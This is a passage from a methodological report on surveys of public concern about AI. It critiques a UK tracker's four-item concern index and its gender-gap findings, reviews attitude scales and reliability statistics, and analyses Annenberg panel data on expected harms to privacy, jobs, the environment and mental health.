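| Everyone | 17.5% | 14.7% | 20.4% | 5.7 |
| Chose mental health | 22.2% | 13.9% | 33.4% | 19.5 |
| Chose climate | 23.1% | 18.7% | 27.8% | 9.1 |
| Chose privacy | 16.4% | 11.8% | 21.0% | 9.2 |
| Chose jobs | 15.0% | 11.9% | 18.7% | 6.9 |

People who chose jobs or privacy use AI somewhat less than average, while those who chose mental health or climate use it more. The climate result is less likely to be a fluke because it recurs in a separate question about the risks of *data use*, where 30% of the 547 people who named environmental harm were frequent users of AI. Yet each of the four choices adds the same 0.25 to the index.

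The opposing tendencies nearly cancel out. The average of the four rates of use, weighted by the number of people who chose each risk, is 17.2%, almost the same as the 17.5% for everyone, so the index has practically no linear relation to frequent use in the whole sample. The same calculation gives 12.8% for women, below their overall 14.7%, and 22.1% for men, above their overall 20.4%. A higher score therefore goes with slightly less use among women and slightly more among men. Feature importance doesn't show the direction of a relation, so the index can help to predict men's use even if no man avoided AI out of worry.

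Age probably accounts for part of this pattern. Younger adults use AI far more, and in 2023 they were also more likely than older adults to choose mental health. The index might show a clearer link with low use within a single age band, which supports the researchers' use of separate forests. They could settle whether it does by publishing the rate of use at each score for each band.

Some risks outside the index fit the theory better than two of the risks in it. Frequent use was lowest among people who chose loss of control over AI, at 13.2%, followed by loss of creativity at 14.1% and disinformation at 14.4%. Anyone who chose only these three risks scores 0 on the index.

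### Concern and the gap between women and men

Concern could produce a gender gap in two ways. Women might be more concerned than men, or the same level of concern might deter women more.

The index shows almost no difference in concern between women and men. Splitting the counts by sex, using the shares in the appendix, gives a mean of about 0.204 for women and 0.200 for men. Women were slightly more likely to choose jobs (39% to 36%) and mental health (11% to 9%), while men were slightly more likely to choose privacy and climate. This gives little support to the suggestion in the title of *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, though the index may be at fault. On the rating question about AI's impact on society, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found a clear difference between the sexes. The odds that a woman expected a positive impact were 0.60 times those of a man, after allowing for age,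 education, region and several other traits. A good measure of concern should pick up a difference of that size, but a count of the few choices each respondent was allowed apparently doesn't.

For the second route, Stephany and Duszynski point to the wider gender gaps in AI use among people who chose each of the four risks. Jobs and privacy fit, because women who chose either one use AI about three points less than women in general, while men's use is less than two points lower for jobs and slightly higher for privacy. Climate doesn't fit, because women who chose it use AI four points more than other women, and the gap is wider only because the increase is even larger among men.

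The gap in AI use between men and women is largest among respondents who chose the mental health risk, where it is 13.8 points wider than in the whole sample. Men's higher use relative to the whole sample accounts for 13.0 of those points, and women's lower use for 0.8. In the earlier version, the researchers attributed such gaps to "substantial decreases in AI use among women", but the mental health figures do not support this in either version.

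This gap is 16.8 points in the text of the paper's current version and 19.5 in the appendix. Stephany and Duszynski do not explain the difference, but the text probably kept figures from the earlier version. That version has a table with a gap of 16.8 points, based on 487 people instead of 490, and several other figures in the current text also match that table rather than the new appendix. For ages 18 to 24, the disagreement is larger, with 13.9 points in the text and 9.4 in the appendix. Weighting may have contributed to these differences, since women make up the same share of the new appendix's total as of the tracker's weighted sample.

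Neither figure for mental health is precise. About 212 men and 278 women chose that risk, so the gap would have a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points even if this were a simple random sample. The study's most striking figure, the gap in personal use among people who chose mental health and also rated their AI literacy highly, is even less reliable. It is 45.7 points in the text and 48.9 in the appendix. If literacy and the choice of mental health were unrelated, only about 75 respondents would be in this group, and the margin would be around 20 points. This gap is also the largest of dozens the researchers calculated for pairs of traits, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high.

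Careless respondents could also distort the results for rarely chosen concerns. If 5% of this opt-in sample, 246 people, ticked three boxes at random, about 67 of them would tick mental health and about the same number would tick jobs. They would make up one in seven of the people who chose mental health, but only one in 28 of those who chose jobs. If many of them also claimed to use AI every week, the rate of use would look too high for mental health and climate and hardly change for jobs, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Nobody has shown that this happened in the tracker. The raw data might show whether the men in question answered the rest of the questionnaire sensibly.

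The four concerns matter less at work. The gap there is 2.2 points for everyone, 2.3 for people who chose jobs, 2.5 for climate, 6.2 for privacy and 12.0 for mental health.

Women's caution about AI may also come from a general reluctance to take risks, not only from concern about particular harms. Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk* describes a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in which women were more sceptical of AI than men. The researchers found that risk orientation (roughly, a person's general willingness to take risks) and exposure both helped to explain the difference. Someone who dislikes risk in general may both distrust AI and avoid using it, and a survey list of AI's risks would then measure the distrust but not its cause.

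### Concern as a reasonable response

Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's hesitation may be a sensible response to real harms rather than a mistake to correct. These harms include AI's environmental impact, bias and misinformation. They do not see men's higher use as the standard women should meet. They therefore propose that training continue, but that governments and companies also strengthen privacy protection, make someone accountable when AI does damage, and be open about its effects on work and the environment. The earlier version put more weight on changing perceptions, for example by "reducing pessimism about AI's societal impact".

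Much of this argument would hold even if the index were a poor measure, because whether stronger privacy rules are worth having doesn't depend on who uses chatbots. But the prediction that such reforms would lead more women to use AI relies on the measurement. The survey gives this prediction some support for privacy and jobs, where concerned women use AI less, and very little for climate.

The researchers state three limitations. Respondents reported their own AI use and literacy, and a high literacy rating may partly reflect confidence. The two waves questioned different people, so the matched comparison can't rule out unmeasured differences between the people it paired. The results also come from one country, where the gap is smaller than in some others. The researchers don't list the cap of three choices, although it affects the index more directly than the limitations they do list.

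The American gender gap in chatbot use has changed quickly since the tracker's last wave. Pew Research Center (2026) found that men and women are now equally likely to say they use chatbots. Two years earlier, men were 11 points ahead, according to The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing*, which adds that women still have less confidence and trust in AI. People who say they use chatbots may not use them every week, so a gap in frequent use may remain. But if women caught up while trusting AI less, distrust was probably not what had kept most of them from trying it.

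## Concern scales whose items were tested together

Stephany and Duszynski built their index from four options that officials had written for another purpose. Psychologists who want a single score usually start by deciding what it should measure. They write more items than they need, give them all to the same people and keep those whose answers correlate, which makes the score a reflective index.

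### From a pool of statements to a scale

Researchers first assemble a pool of items. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* describes a pool of 96 statements, some of them reworded from scales about robots. Tests on 604 US adults reduced these to 16, half measuring positive attitudes and half negative ones. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, took 63 items from existing scales and adapted them to AI. They tried the questionnaire on 150 people to check that it was clear, then surveyed 1,151 adults. Later tests can't reveal or make up for a subject missing from the pool, such as climate if nobody writes an item about data centres.

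The next step is factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that could produce the correlations among the items. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. With a single factor, the predicted correlation between two items is the product of their loadings.

In *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini asked 230 UK adults to rate five statements from 1 to 10. Four were favourable: AI will improve my life, AI will improve my work, I will use AI in future, and AI is positive for humanity. The fifth called AI a threat to humans, and Grassini reversed its scores. The four favourable items correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.77, but the threat item correlated with them at only 0.15 to 0.34, so Grassini dropped it. In the four-item version, the statements about life and work have loadings of 0.89 and 0.86. The product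 of these loadings is about 0.76, very close to the observed correlation of 0.77 between them.

That first analysis was exploratory, meaning that Grassini used the data to choose the number of factors. Grassini then ran a confirmatory analysis on 300 US adults with the number fixed at one in advance, and this model reproduced the new correlations well.

The result is a tidy scale that contains no item about concern. Someone who expects AI to improve their life and also thinks it threatens humanity gets a high score. The weak correlations may come partly from the wording, since people who agree with everything will accept both the threat and the benefits. But they also suggest that a low score on an attitude scale is a poor substitute for a measure of worry. (The abbreviation AIAS causes some confusion here, because it also belongs to the AI Anxiety Scale, a separate questionnaire.)

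### Cronbach's alpha, and what it misses

After choosing the items, researchers check reliability, usually with Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, each $s_i^2$ is the variance of one item (how widely its answers spread), and $s_T^2$ is the variance of people's total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the totals spread more widely and alpha rises.

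Suppose Helen, Marcus and Priya, the invented respondents from the UK tracker, rate their concern about the four harms from 1 to 5.

| | Jobs | Privacy | Mental health | Climate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Marcus | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Priya | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

The item variances add up to 4, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.89. Most researchers would consider that figure good, but three people are far too few for a reliable estimate.

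The four items measure more than one worry. Answers on jobs and privacy match exactly, as do those on mental health and climate, but the correlation between the two pairs is only 0.5.

Alpha can be high even when a scale measures two unrelated concerns, because it depends on the average correlation between items, and different patterns of correlation can have the same average. For example, a scale might have four items about jobs and four about mental health, all with equal variance. If items correlate at 0.7 within each group and at zero between groups, alpha is still 0.77, although a factor analysis would find two factors of equal size.

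Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, tested a nine-item scale called ATTARI-WHE on 1,083 people in Germany. It has three statements each about AI in work, healthcare and education, covering beliefs, feelings and behaviour. The alpha for all nine statements is 0.89.

They then compared five possible factor structures using several measures of fit, including CFI and RMSEA. A perfect fit has a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0, and they regarded a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08 as acceptable. The one-factor model met neither threshold, with a CFI of 0.83 and an RMSEA of 0.15. A model with separate factors for the three areas and the three kinds of response had a CFI of 0.99 and an RMSEA of 0.05. The healthcare and education scores correlate at only 0.51, so people may welcome AI in a clinic but dislike it in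 a classroom. The total score is still usable as a rough summary because a general factor accounts for about two-thirds of the variation that the items share.

Uğur and Dursun report an alpha of 0.93 for their 63 items, although those items form nine separate factors. With so many items, an average correlation of about 0.18 between them is enough to produce that alpha.

Careless answers can also inflate alpha. About 13% of the German respondents exceeded a cut-off for giving nearly identical answers throughout, though some of them may simply have had uniform views.

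Alpha also does not measure stability over time. Gnambs and colleagues adapted their scale from a twelve-item one, whose scores correlated at 0.80 when the same people answered it twice. They have not yet run this check on their shorter version.

### An eight-item measure of concern

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, come closer to measuring concern itself. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 US adults how "concerned or worried" they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned). The respondents came from a commercial panel and were not a probability sample, but they matched census figures for age, gender, education, region and race.

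| Possible outcome | Average | Very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake photos and audio influence an election | 5.34 | 57% |
| AI calls or messages trick people into giving up personal information | 5.26 | 54% |
| AI threatens your job, which you trained for and enjoy | 4.56 | 39% |
| Young children learn from kitten-like robots and prefer them to people | 4.47 | 38% |
| Robots become conscious | 4.42 | 37% |
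| Predictive software leads to over-policing of some communities | 4.29 | 34% |
| An AI robot recommends your cancer treatment | 4.27 | 33% |
| Robots become caregivers for the elderly | 4.00 | 30% |

The list has no item on climate or mental health. The item about children and robots touches on social development, but no item covers worry about adults who confide in chatbots. The only privacy item is about fraud, in which a victim hands over the data. The UK tracker's option was about data being collected and used without consent, so the two could easily give different results. Jobs are the only one of the four harms that the scale covers fully. The jobs item measures personal concern, because it describes a threat to "your job", whereas the election item is about society. An average of the eight items therefore mixes personal and societal concern.

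The alpha of 0.87 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46 between items, far higher than in the 63-item questionnaire. Palm and colleagues report no factor analysis of these eight items, but they found a single factor in another of their scales, which asks whether AI's impact on jobs, healthcare and three other areas will be positive or negative.

They give 4.45 as the average across the eight concerns, but the item averages in their appendix have a mean of 4.58. The lower figure may be a mistake, since 4.45 is also the constant in their regression. Both figures fall between "moderately concerned" and "concerned".

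### Sixteen concerns, one item each

The website Clearer Thinking used a longer list in October 2025. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in random order from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were the top three concerns, and job losses came fourth. Relationships with AI companions, the item closest to mental health, came fifteenth. The suffering of AI systems came last and was the only concern with an average below 2 (somewhat concerned). The report acknowledges that the list had no item on environmental damage.

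Half the participants saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The average rating was 0.14 points higher in the second group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. infers that extra detail probably doesn't skew surveys of this kind much. That may be right, but about 200 people per group is too few to rule out a small effect.

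Participants also rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Forty-three percent were more concerned about society, and only 2% were more concerned about their own lives.

| Measure | Respondents | Alpha | Factors | Coverage of the four harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight concerns (Palm and colleagues) | 1,330 in the US | 0.87 | Not reported | Jobs; privacy in part |
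| AI Attitude Scale, four items (Grassini) | 230 in the UK, 300 in the US | 0.90 | One | None |
| ATTARI-WHE, nine items (Gnambs and colleagues) | 1,083 in Germany | 0.89 | Several, plus a general one | None |
| Sixteen concerns (Travis M.) | 403 in the US | About 0.94, estimated from the average correlation | One dominant | Jobs; privacy and mental health in part |
| AI anxiety, 63 items (Uğur and Dursun) | 1,151 adults | 0.93 | Nine | Jobs; privacy in part |

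### Comparing groups and comparing measures

A scale can work well overall and still give a false comparison between groups if it lacks measurement invariance. Invariance means that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Suppose men and women are equally worried about AI in general, but women rate the jobs item one point higher because more of them do office work that AI might take over. Women would then score 0.25 points higher on a four-item average.

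To check whether a scale works the same way in different groups, researchers test whether its loadings and intercepts (the answers expected from people at the same level of the attitude) are the same in each group. Gnambs and colleagues compared groups by sex, age, education and employment. No intercept differed by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. One loading was clearly lower among part-time workers, but the scale otherwise worked similarly across groups, so differences in average scores are probably real differences in attitude.

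Palm and colleagues found that women scored 0.27 points higher than men on their seven-point concern scale, after allowing for other traits. Without an invariance test, it is unclear how much of this gap reflects general concern and how much comes from particular items, such as those about children or care of the elderly. The index based on the UK pick-list showed almost no gender difference. The use of a rating scale rather than a pick-list may not be the only reason, because the two surveys also cover different countries and harms.

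Researchers also compare a new scale with related measures. The correlation should be clear but well short of 1, or the new scale adds nothing. Grassini found that the four-item attitude scale correlated at 0.48 with a measure of positive attitudes to technology in general and at −0.30 with one of negative attitudes. Palm and colleagues found greater concern among people who wanted scientists to understand all the problems before releasing more AI, as one would expect of a valid measure.

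All these comparisons are between answers to the same questionnaire, and people may try to keep their answers consistent. A tougher test would be whether the scores predict what people later do. Gnambs and colleagues list this as future work for their scale.

### One worry or several?

If concern about AI is a single dimension, most reasonable choices of harms for an index will rank people in much the same order, but if there are several dimensions, the choice largely determines who counts as concerned.

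The Clearer Thinking data support a single dimension. All the correlations between the 16 concerns were positive, averaging 0.48, and one factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. But a correlation of 0.48 means that answers on one concern explain only about 23% of the variation in another, so many people must have been very worried about one thing and much less worried about another.

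Uğur and Dursun, by contrast, found nine factors in 806 of their respondents and confirmed them in the other 345. Fear of being replaced at work was a separate factor from fear of surveillance and from unease about dealing with AI directly. Two of the nine factors measure confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI rather than anxiety.

Differences in questionnaire design can help explain why the two results differ. A factor analysis can identify a separate jobs factor only if the questionnaire has several items about jobs. Uğur and Dursun had six, taken from scales designed to measure different anxieties separately. The Clearer Thinking list had one item per concern, so any variation specific to jobs counted as leftover variation. All 16 items also used the same answer options and ran in the same direction, so a habit of choosing high numbers would strengthen the general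 factor.

Another approach is to group people instead of items. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analysed the answers of 5,255 US adults to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Six items covered concern about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job loss. Three more covered trust, regulation, and excitement or concern about AI in general. The researchers used latent class analysis, which looks for groups within which a person's answer to one item doesn't help predict their answers to the others, and settled on four groups.

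| Group | Share | Usual answer to the six concern items |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half at the low end |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |

Rafe and colleagues' table of groups suggests that Americans sit on a single continuum from low to high concern, although the researchers conclude that they do not. The four groups look like successive levels of concern, and none is, say, alarmed about jobs but relaxed about privacy. Distrust of AI rises in the same order, from the Moderate Skeptics (46%) through the Concerned Pragmatists (68%) to Extreme Alarm (79%).

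Two technical results are also consistent with a continuum. The main measure of fit kept improving as groups were added, up to seven, as it would if the method were dividing a continuous scale into smaller and smaller segments. And in 26 of the 36 pairs of items, the answers were still related within the groups. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to items sharing an answer format, which may be part of the reason, but it would also happen if people within each group still differed in how worried they were.

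The best evidence that the groups are distinct comes from a question about whether AI or humans drive better. Moderate Skeptics rated AI drivers lower than any other group did, including the far more worried Extreme Alarm group. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to the Moderate Skeptics' distrust of AI, which they call the second-highest, but in their own figures it ranks third of the four groups.

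An older Pew survey shows a similar pattern. *It's not the AI, it's us* (He, 2025) used answers from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, to divide about 9,900 respondents into Skeptics (30%), the Cautious (44%) and Optimists (27%). Skeptics were the most negative about all six technologies the paper then compared, from driverless cars to brain implants, and Optimists were the least negative.

This method was unlikely to find groups that differed in anything but their level of concern. He's analysis first averaged twelve ratings into two scores, one for uses of AI and one for changes to human abilities, which would have hidden any group with an unusual mix of worries about AI. The general attitude also mattered much more for some technologies than for others: by He's test statistics, it accounts for about 19% of the variation in views on driverless cars but less than 2% for facial recognition.

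People seem to have a general level of concern about AI, along with specific worries that vary partly independently of it. An average of their answers can therefore rank people roughly by general concern, but it is a poor guide to what each person is worried about. The evidence on the four harms is incomplete. In the 2024 Pew data, concern about privacy and concern about jobs were related about as strongly as the other pairs of concerns. None of these studies included a question about climate, so they can't show whether concern about it belongs in the same score.

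### The AI Exposure Index: acceptance, trust and risk in one score

Rafe and colleagues found that the six concern items were more closely associated with one another than with trust in AI to make important decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.33 to 0.45 among the concern items, but only 0.13 to 0.18 between those items and trust. Some researchers nevertheless combine concern and trust.

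The University of South Carolina surveys about 1,050 US adults roughly every six months. In its report on the December 2025 wave, University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, the research team introduces an AI Exposure Index that combines acceptance, confidence and the perception of risk. The project's website, University of South Carolina's *The future is here. Are we ready?*, lists four components:

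- whether people find the professional use of AI acceptable for various communication tasks;
- whether they think AI benefits society, democracy and journalism;
- whether they trust AI-generated content and their own ability to detect it;
- whether they downplay risks such as misinformation, polarisation and job losses.

The name is misleading because none of the four components measures how much contact a person has with AI. Only the last component is about concern, and of the four harms covered in this report, it mentions only jobs. Its label, "risk minimization", implies that people who see little danger are underestimating the risk.

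Mixing the components makes a middling score hard to interpret. A reporter who uses AI every day, trusts it and expects it to put half the newsroom out of work could get the same score as someone with no strong views. If trust and worry about jobs both rose over the next year, the index might not change. The team notes in its report that many respondents think AI both helps people find accurate information and increases misinformation, and a composite of this kind hides those mixed views.

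The University of South Carolina report describes the public as polarised, with almost half confident about AI and the rest cautious. The university's website also describes a rough split, but adds that most Americans fall between the two poles. If so, the near-even split is weak evidence of polarisation, because dividing any symmetrical spread of scores at its midpoint produces two groups of about the same size.

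The University of South Carolina's *Sampling, Credits* (2024), the methods note for the first wave, describes the respondents as a probability sample, but they came from a panel supplied by the survey company Qualtrics, which normally relies on opt-in panels.

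## The Annenberg survey: expected effects rated one by one

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked Americans to rate AI's likely effects on privacy, jobs, the environment and mental health separately, on the same scale. Unlike respondents to the UK tracker, they didn't have to leave out one harm to name another. The survey also uses a probability sample. But the centre spread the four items over two waves, which makes them awkward to combine into a concern index.

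### Two waves of one panel

The survey firm SSRS questioned 1,330 US citizens aged 18 and over between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. Most answered online and a few by telephone. Of the people questioned in the first round, 1,241 (93%) took part again in the second.

All the respondents belong to a panel that SSRS recruited from a random sample of household addresses. According to Su and colleagues, SSRS recruited extra people from several groups, including adults who had not finished high school, Spanish speakers, Republicans and people under 25. It invited 2,678 panel members to the first survey in 2024. Only 60% completed it, and SSRS dropped nearly all the others from later waves. Those who remain are probably more willing than most people to give their opinions.

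### A forecast, not a worry

The question is "what type of impact do you think artificial intelligence (AI) will have" on each area over the next ten years. The answers are very positive, somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat negative, very negative and not sure. In total, the question covers 13 areas, seven from the spring and six from the summer.

In this question, respondents rate the effects they expect, not how worried they are. Helen, the invented payroll clerk, expects a somewhat negative effect on the environment but is not very worried about it. A father who worries about his son's attachment to a chatbot might still expect AI to be good for mental health by 2036 because he thinks companies will have fixed the problem by then. The centre's only AI question about worry is about respondents' own jobs.

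The items name a subject without saying what AI might do to it. "Personal privacy and data security" covers both companies that collect data without consent and hackers who steal it, so it is broader than the UK tracker's privacy option. "Environmental protection and sustainability" could make respondents think of either the electricity that data centres use or satellites that spot illegal logging. In the UK, 54% expected AI to have a positive effect on monitoring climate change, so respondents who think of the satellites could answer quite differently.

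The middle answer is also ambiguous. Someone who expects large benefits and large harms can choose "equally positive and negative", and so can someone who thinks AI will make no difference, because the scale has no option for that.

### What people expect

| Area | Wave | Positive | Equal | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 6% | 17% | 69% | 8% |
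| Employment and jobs | Summer | 12% | 23% | 58% | 7% |
| Environmental protection and sustainability | Summer | 15% | 22% | 48% | 15% |
| Mental health and well-being | Spring | 17% | 21% | 48% | 14% |

Respondents were also most likely to expect a very negative effect on privacy (45%), compared with 32% for jobs, 31% for the environment and 25% for mental health.

Almost half of the Americans in the Annenberg survey expect AI to damage mental health, while only 10% of respondents to the UK tracker chose mental health as one of AI's greatest risks. The surveys cover different countries and years, but much of the gap is probably because the tracker let respondents choose no more than three risks.

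The three summer items can be ranked, because the same people answered them in one sitting and the gaps of about ten points are too large to be chance. Where mental health ranks is less certain. The share of people expecting a negative effect is half a point lower for mental health than for the environment, but the two figures are four months apart. In that time opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, so views on AI and the environment may have changed too.

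In its full results, the Annenberg Public Policy Center warns readers not to treat the 13 areas as a ranking from a single wave. Its press release for the same results, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), still calls privacy the worst-rated of the 13. That is very likely true, since no area rated in the spring came within 20 points of privacy's share of negative ratings.

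### Net scores

A net score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. For mental health it is 16.8 − 47.6, or −30.8. The other net scores are −32.9 for the environment, −46.5 for jobs and −62.8 for privacy.

Official statisticians have long used such scores. *The Joint Harmonised EU Programme of Business and Consumer Surveys* (European Commission, 2023) describes monthly surveys of firms and consumers that report the answers to each question as a "balance", calculated in the same way. A balance is a single figure that is easy to follow over time, but it leaves out how many people gave a middling answer and how strongly the others felt.

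The area that looks worst depends on the measure used. Of the seven areas rated in spring, mental health had the largest share of respondents expecting a negative effect, at 48%. For relations between the United States and China, 43% expected a negative effect and only 5% a positive one, which gave the lowest net score, −38. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) ranks the areas by the share expecting a positive effect, which also puts US–China relations last.

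The China item is also labelled inconsistently. The centre's August report gives the same percentages under the heading "U.S. competition with China", but a person could expect AI both to worsen relations with China and to help the United States compete. The label for mental health is the same in both reports.

### The people who are not sure

The centre includes people who are not sure, and the few who refuse to answer, in the total when it calculates percentages. Leaving them out would make every net score more extreme:

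$$\text{net score without "not sure"} = \frac{\text{published net score}}{1 - \text{share not sure}}$$

| Area | Negative, everyone | Negative, without "not sure" | Net, everyone | Net, without "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 69% | about 75% | −63 | about −68 |
| Jobs | 58% | about 62% | −46 | about −50 |
| Environment | 48% | about 57% | −33 | about −39 |
| Mental health | 48% | about 55% | −31 | about −36 |

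On the second basis, majorities expect harm to the environment and to mental health. The four harms stay in the same order, but the ranking of all 13 areas changes. Thirty percent of respondents were not sure about relations with China. Without them, that area's net score would be about −54, which would move it from fifth-worst to third-worst, ahead of jobs.

If the questionnaire had not offered "not sure" and the 14% who were unsure about mental health had split evenly between positive and negative answers, the negative share would have risen but the net score would have stayed at −31.

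In *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024), 4,810 Americans answered eight policy questions, and a random half could choose "don't know". The option changed the balance of opinion on some issues, generally by one to three points. It had larger effects on the gaps between groups when the questions were demanding, because people who knew less about politics chose it more often. AI's effect on sustainability is plausibly a demanding subject, so offering the option here seems right.

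### Age, party and use of AI

The table gives the share of each group who expect a negative effect.

| Group | Privacy | Jobs | Environment | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 72% | 69% | 67% | 53% |
| Aged 30–49 | 72% | 57% | 53% | 55% |
| Aged 50–64 | 68% | 60% | 41% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 64% | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| Democrats | 74% | 66% | 58% | 52% |
| Independents | 68% | 57% | 50% | 38% |
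| Republicans | 65% | 50% | 37% | 46% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 68% | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| Used it once to a few times | 69% | 59% | 47% | 50% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 69% | 57% | 46% | 45% |

The age gap is largest on the environment. Sixty-seven percent of people under 30 expect AI to harm it, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. The youngest group had only 213 respondents, but the 32-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 11 points.

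Part of the age gap arises because 23% of the oldest group had no view on AI's effect on the environment, compared with 5% of the youngest. Among people with a view, about 71% of the youngest and 45% of the oldest expected harm, which narrows the gap to roughly 25 points.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures by party depend on how it sorts respondents into parties. Its May report on the spring wave said that 54% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans expected AI to harm mental health. In August it grouped the same respondents differently, and the same answers produced figures of 52% and 46%, reducing the gap from 12 points to six. The party gaps on the environment (21 points) and jobs (16 points) are large enough that they would probably remain clear after a similar regrouping.

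How much people use AI is less closely linked to their views on the four harms than to their opinion of AI in general. Fifty-four percent of non-users expect AI's overall impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. This gap persisted after the centre controlled for party, age, education and several other traits. On privacy and jobs, however, almost equal shares of the two groups expect a negative effect. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the survey, says in the August press release that heavy users' optimism "disappears" on such questions.

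This reading is fair for privacy but too strong for jobs. Sixteen percent of heavy users expect AI to be good for jobs, compared with 7% of non-users, and the net scores are −41 for heavy users and −51 for non-users. Non-users were also more often unsure about each of the four harms. Among people with a view, non-users were more negative than heavy users on all four, by about 5 points on privacy, 7 on jobs, 11 on mental health and 16 on the environment. Only the environment gap is clearly larger than chance could produce.

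### How stable one person's answers are

The centre asked each of the four harm items only once, so nobody knows how many people would give the same answers again. It repeated five other questions, and for four of them it reports the correlation between people's spring and summer answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

| Repeated question | Correlation |
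|---|---|
| How often they had used AI in the past month | 0.66 |
| AI's expected impact on the United States | 0.64 |
| How much they had heard about AI | 0.56 |
| Support for new data centres in their area | 0.55 |

The question about AI's impact on the country is the best guide to the harm items because it has the same ten-year horizon and answer scale. Its spring and summer answers have a correlation of 0.64, so the spring answers explain about 41% of the variation in the summer ones.

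The rest of the variation comes from both real changes of mind and random error, such as a hasty click or a wavering choice between "equal" and "somewhat negative". Antoun and Cernat (2026) explain in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* that a correlation between two interviews measures reliability only if nobody's true view has changed and nobody remembers their earlier answer. They separate error from change with a model that needs at least three waves of interviews.

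In long-running panels from seven countries, Antoun and Cernat found a reliability of about 0.94 for questions about facts and about 0.77 for people's assessments of their own health or satisfaction. If the Annenberg question also had a reliability of 0.77, people's true views in spring and summer would correlate at 0.64/0.77, or about 0.83. But Antoun and Cernat also cite averages of 0.66 to 0.68 for non-factual questions in the US General Social Survey. With a reliability of 0.67, the correlation between true views would be about 0.96, and hardly anyone would have changed their mind. Two waves of data are not enough to tell which reliability is closer to that of the Annenberg question.

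A value of 0.64 is not unusually low for a single question about opinions. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* reports that only 45% of 293 items from that survey had reliabilities above 0.70. Scales with several items are usually more reliable. In *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, 378 postgraduate students in China answered a multi-item scale of attitudes to generative AI twice, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.86.

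"Not sure" answers also seem partly stable. The correlation for AI's impact on the country covers 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably because the other 12% were unsure in at least one wave. Since 8 to 9% were unsure in each wave, around half of them must have been unsure in both.

### Change between waves and within persons

To estimate change over the four months, the centre compares the full spring sample with the full summer one and also averages the changes in answers among the 1,241 people who took part in both.

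The estimated change in the share expecting a negative impact on the country is −2.4 points by the first method (95% confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4) and −1.4 points by the second (−5.1 to +2.3). Both intervals include zero, so neither method shows a real change. The only clear shift, on data centres, is about 12 points by either method.

The interval within persons is narrower because much of the luck of the draw cancels out. If the spring sample happened to contain too many pessimists, most of them were still there in the summer. For samples of equal size,

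$$\text{margin on the change} = m\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

where *m* is the margin in each wave and *r* is the correlation between people's two answers. With *m* at 3.5 points, separate samples (*r* = 0) would give 4.9 points. The actual margin within persons was 3.7, which implies an *r* of about 0.45. (This is lower than 0.64 because it treats each answer as simply negative or not.) To match that precision with different people each time, the centre would have needed about 2,200 respondents in each wave.

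A panel can also show changes in opposite directions that cancel out overall. Datta, O’Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, call the total movement gross change and what remains after the cancelling net change. Repeated cross-sections show only net change. The centre doesn't publish the gross change, but the width of its interval implies that roughly a quarter of the 1,241 respondents expected a negative impact in only one of the two waves. Almost as many people moved one way as the other. Some of that movement must be random error.

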